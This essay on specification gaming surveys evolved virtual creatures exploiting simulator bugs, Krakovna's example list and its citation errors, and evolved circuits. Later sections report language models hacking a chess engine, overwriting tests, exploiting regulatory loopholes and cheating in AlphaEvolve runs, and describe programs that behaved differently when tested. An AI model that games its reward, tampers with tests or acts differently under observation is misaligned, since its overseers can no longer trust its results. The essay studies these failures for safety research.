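Researchers added most of the safeguards in these cases after watching something go wrong, though Taylor and Massey's automatic checks for explosions were an exception. Dharna and colleagues think repeated testing is unavoidable, and they advise researchers not to trust a new objective even after extensive experiments.

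The worked example suggests another check that takes little computation: retesting the winning creatures with a shorter time step. Halving the step cuts the energy from an undetected overlap to a quarter, so a creature that depends on that energy should slow down sharply. Some legitimate gaits are also sensitive to small changes, so a slowdown would be a reason to inspect the creature, not proof of an exploit. This check would probably have exposed Cheney's vibrating robots and Sims's twitching swimmers. It would not have caught the box surfers, because their force had nothing to push against at any step size.

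## Why simulator bugs are listed as specification gaming

Sims's twitching creatures scored as fast swimmers only because the simulator was wrong. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whether the simulator is part of the specification. Lehman and colleagues put such cases in a separate category from badly chosen fitness functions. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, put both kinds on a single list that others in the field often cite.

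### Krakovna's list and its sources

Krakovna announced the list on 2 April 2018 in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, less than four weeks after the Lehman collection first appeared online. Krakovna wanted to bring together examples from several existing lists. The copy of the post in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* links to them: a web page by the writer Gwern Branwen, a blog post by Alex Irpan on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, and the Lehman collection. Readers could submit further examples through a form. The list began with 30 entries and had around 60 by April 2020, according to a DeepMind article by Krakovna and colleagues.

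Longterm Wiki's summary refers to "hundreds of examples", which seems far too high. A copy of a later version of the list has about 70, including several on language models. The copy has the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, but DeepMind (2022) uses that term for a different problem, in which a system learns an undesired goal even though the specification rewards only the intended behaviour.

In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna calls specification gaming a somewhat vague category and limits it to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely poor.

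Seven entries have titles beginning "Evolved creatures". An older copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives the original source of each example and who supplied it. The source for "clapping" (the jumpers that knocked their corners together) and "twitching" is Sims's 1994 SIGGRAPH paper, and the source for "floor collisions" is the 2013 paper by Cheney and colleagues. All three are credited to the Lehman collection, and two of them also to Janelle Shane, who writes about odd behaviour in AI systems.

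Neither of the original papers describes the exploits, so citing Sims (1994) alone does not support a claim about the twitching swimmers. The Lehman collection is the right source for the exploits, and the older papers are useful for how the experiments worked. The list also gives Sims's paper the title of the film, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, when the paper is called *Evolving Virtual Creatures*.

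The later copy makes a wrong citation more likely because its entries for the three exploits name only Sims or Cheney, not the Lehman collection. It also mixes up two other examples. The older copy has an entry about a computer game in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. The later copy keeps that entry's title and source but describes a different simulation, from 1994, in which creatures lived by eating their own offspring.

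### Exploiting the score without breaking the physics

Krakovna's list also includes Sims's toppling walkers, whose movement obeyed the simulated physics. Peter Krcah's jumpers exploited their score in a similar way, and they show how repairing a score can open another loophole. Krcah built on Sims's work using a different simulator, and at first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, since its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground.

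Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. This swung the foot high into the air, which the program counted as a jump.

A perfect simulator would have given this pole-vaulter the same score, and a real robot with the same shape and strength could do the same trick. Sims scored jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part, so raising the foot would have gained little once the head was near the ground. But this measure could not exclude the creatures that knocked their corners together, because their whole bodies did leave the simulated ground.

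Rerunning the winning creature in an accurate simulator, scored the same way, can separate the two kinds of failure. The fallers and pole-vaulters would still do well, but the twitching swimmers, corner-knocking jumpers and vibrating robots would not.

The later copy of Krakovna's list gives an intended goal and a misspecified goal for each example. The table sets these goals beside the categories that Lehman and colleagues used, and also includes a chemistry experiment that is harder to classify.

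| Example | Intended goal | Misspecified goal | Category in the Lehman collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | A body with a fast form of locomotion | Velocity | Misspecified fitness function |
| Pole vaulting | A body that can jump | Height of the block that started lowest | Misspecified fitness function |
| Clapping | Jumping height | Jumping height in a physics simulator | Unintended debugging |
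| Twitching | Swimming speed | Swimming speed in a physics simulator | Unintended debugging |
| Floor collisions | Velocity | Velocity in a physics simulator | Unintended debugging |
| Carbon atoms in one place | Physically plausible low-energy arrangements | Low-energy arrangements in a physics model | Misspecified fitness function |

The intended and rewarded goals are different quantities in the falling and pole-vaulting cases, but in the simulator exploits they differ only by the added phrase "in a physics simulator". Sims wanted speed through water and rewarded speed as his program calculated it. On this view, that difference was enough to make the specification wrong.

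Lehman and colleagues connect only the misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, where researchers worry about reward functions that look sensible but lead to perverse results. For simulator bugs, they advise researchers to regularly watch what their simulated solutions do. An early forum post about the collection, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, also distinguishes bugs in the environment from flawed objectives, but presents both as ways existing AI systems misbehave.

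### The carbon atoms that shared one point

In the chemistry experiment, William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The fitness score was the energy calculated by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point.

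Lehman and colleagues do not give the model's equations, but a standard formula from chemistry shows how this can happen. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at a distance r as

E(r) = A · exp(−B · r) − C / r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants chosen to fit a particular material. The first term represents repulsion and can never be greater than A. The second represents attraction and grows without limit as the atoms approach each other. The calculated energy therefore falls towards minus infinity as r goes to zero, although real atoms would repel each other strongly.

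This error does little harm in ordinary use. The formula can work well at realistic distances, and a high-energy barrier keeps gradually moving atoms from reaching the false minimum. But an evolutionary algorithm that can place atoms anywhere can put them there without crossing the barrier. A model can therefore pass every test on realistic arrangements and still fail as a fitness function.

The carbon result was a physics exploit in the sense that an accurate simulator would have given it a terrible score. But the physics model was also the fitness function, so it is equally reasonable to call the fitness function misspecified. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the problem. The physicists patched the model, but the next run produced excellent scores by violating another physical law, and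 they ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that fitness functions often leave out things experts take for granted. Physics engines often leave them out too. Sims had no reason to write a rule against gaining energy by twitching, because that is impossible in real water.

### The objection that reality has no simulator bugs

Krakovna and colleagues avoid the classification problem by using "task specification" broadly, to cover the reward, the choice of training environment and any additional rewards that guide learning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. The simulator is arguably part of what Sims conveyed, because his system defined "swimming" only by how the program calculated movement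 through water.

Under this broad definition, a bug counts as specification gaming only if it also improves the score. Taylor and Massey's exploding creatures suffered from a serious physics failure, but there is no evidence that exploding improved their scores.

Krakovna and colleagues also answer the objection that such examples may seem amusing but are irrelevant to real-world systems, since the real world has no simulator bugs. They say the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers' simplified picture of the environment left out something the agent could exploit. In their example, the designers of an AI system that manages traffic might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the traffic-routing software has no bugs or security holes. A sufficiently capable system could find one and use it.

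The traffic system is hypothetical, but evolution has exploited failures of abstraction in real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at laboratory temperatures and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The main circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to it, apparently because they had been affecting it electromagnetically. In a 2002 experiment on Krakovna's list, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but it produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

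Neither result needed a simulator bug. The engineers had assumed that a circuit's parts interact only through their connections, but evolution used other interactions. These cases support the reply better than the virtual creatures do. They also show how unclear the boundary is, since Lehman and colleagues classify Thompson's circuit as a legitimate solution. Krakovna and colleagues accept that desirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

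Free energy does not carry over to the real world. If someone built one of Cheney's vibrating robots, the floor would not throw it upwards, and the robot would probably wobble. The designer would have wasted some effort, but the failure would be obvious. A traffic system that exploited a security hole would be a more serious problem, because it would succeed by its own measure while in use. The reply is therefore stronger when the flaw exists where people use the system than when it exists only in the simulator.

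Written rules are an environment of the first kind. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* studied language models that learned to find loopholes in regulations through reinforcement learning. The models kept adapting to realistic regulations after earlier loopholes had closed, but their progress levelled off much sooner on rules with deliberately planted loopholes.

### Search without any idea of the designer's intent

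In Longterm Wiki's copy of Krakovna's post, a reader objects that the words "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system knows what the user wants and decides to follow only the letter of the request. This criticism is fair for virtual creatures, because only the score and a few checks on the bodies represented Sims's wishes in his evolutionary loop.

Krakovna and colleagues ask whether it is possible to build agents that correct their designers' false assumptions instead of exploiting them. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm cannot do this because it has no information about what the designer assumed. A system that understands people's intentions could, but it might also work out where a loophole is likely to be, whereas evolution has to find one through random changes. The creatures are therefore a poor guide to how often more capable systems will exploit errors, which could be more or less often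 than evolution does.

Evolution can nevertheless produce behaviour that looks deceptive. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The programs evolved not to reproduce when they received the test's inputs, then reproduced quickly once they were back in the population. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed by chance. This happened because deletion removed the programs that reproduced faster in the test, not because the programs had any concept of a test or of Ofria's purpose.

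Unlike evolved creatures, language models can often describe what a user probably wants. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, often hacked the game unprompted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Arguably, the instruction to win and access to the game's files made hacking look permissible. That dispute is about how a model interprets a request, and evolved creatures offer no evidence on it because they never receive requests.

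### How researchers use the examples now

Forum posts were still linking to Krakovna's announcement in July 2026. In research on language models, "reward hacking" is now the more common term, although people use it in conflicting ways. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes "task gaming" for cheating by a finished model, whatever its cause. The creatures do not fit this narrower term because their exploits arose from selection by a score.

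Recent papers tend to cite the 2020 DeepMind article for the general idea. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites it and draws a distinction much like the one in the Lehman collection, between language models that interfere with the tests of their work, for example by overwriting them, and those that leave the tests alone but exploit unstated assumptions about what counts as a correct answer. Evolved programs interfered with tests long before language models could. In an experiment on automatic program repair, one candidate program deleted the files that contained the correct outputs, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, although it could equally count as a software bug.

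Like the Lehman collection, Krakovna's list is weak evidence of how often specification gaming happens, because people submit only the striking cases. It is better evidence that designers can't rely on closing each loophole as it appears, because its examples exploit so many different assumptions. Benchmarks can measure frequency directly, at least on their own tasks. *SpecBench* (2026), which cites the DeepMind article as a catalogue of cases, reports Thaman's finding that additional reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

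Of the modern systems in these studies, AlphaEvolve is the most similar to Sims's. A language model proposes changes to computer code, and an evolutionary process selects among the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. AlphaEvolve's developers had already identified many common loopholes, and the study's researchers wrote a prompt that checked each experiment for them before it started. The prompt was effective at finding these loopholes, but reward hacks still often emerged during the runs. One user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users got better results by launching a trial run, watching what evolved and restarting with a modified experiment, much as Sims had done when he patched his simulator.
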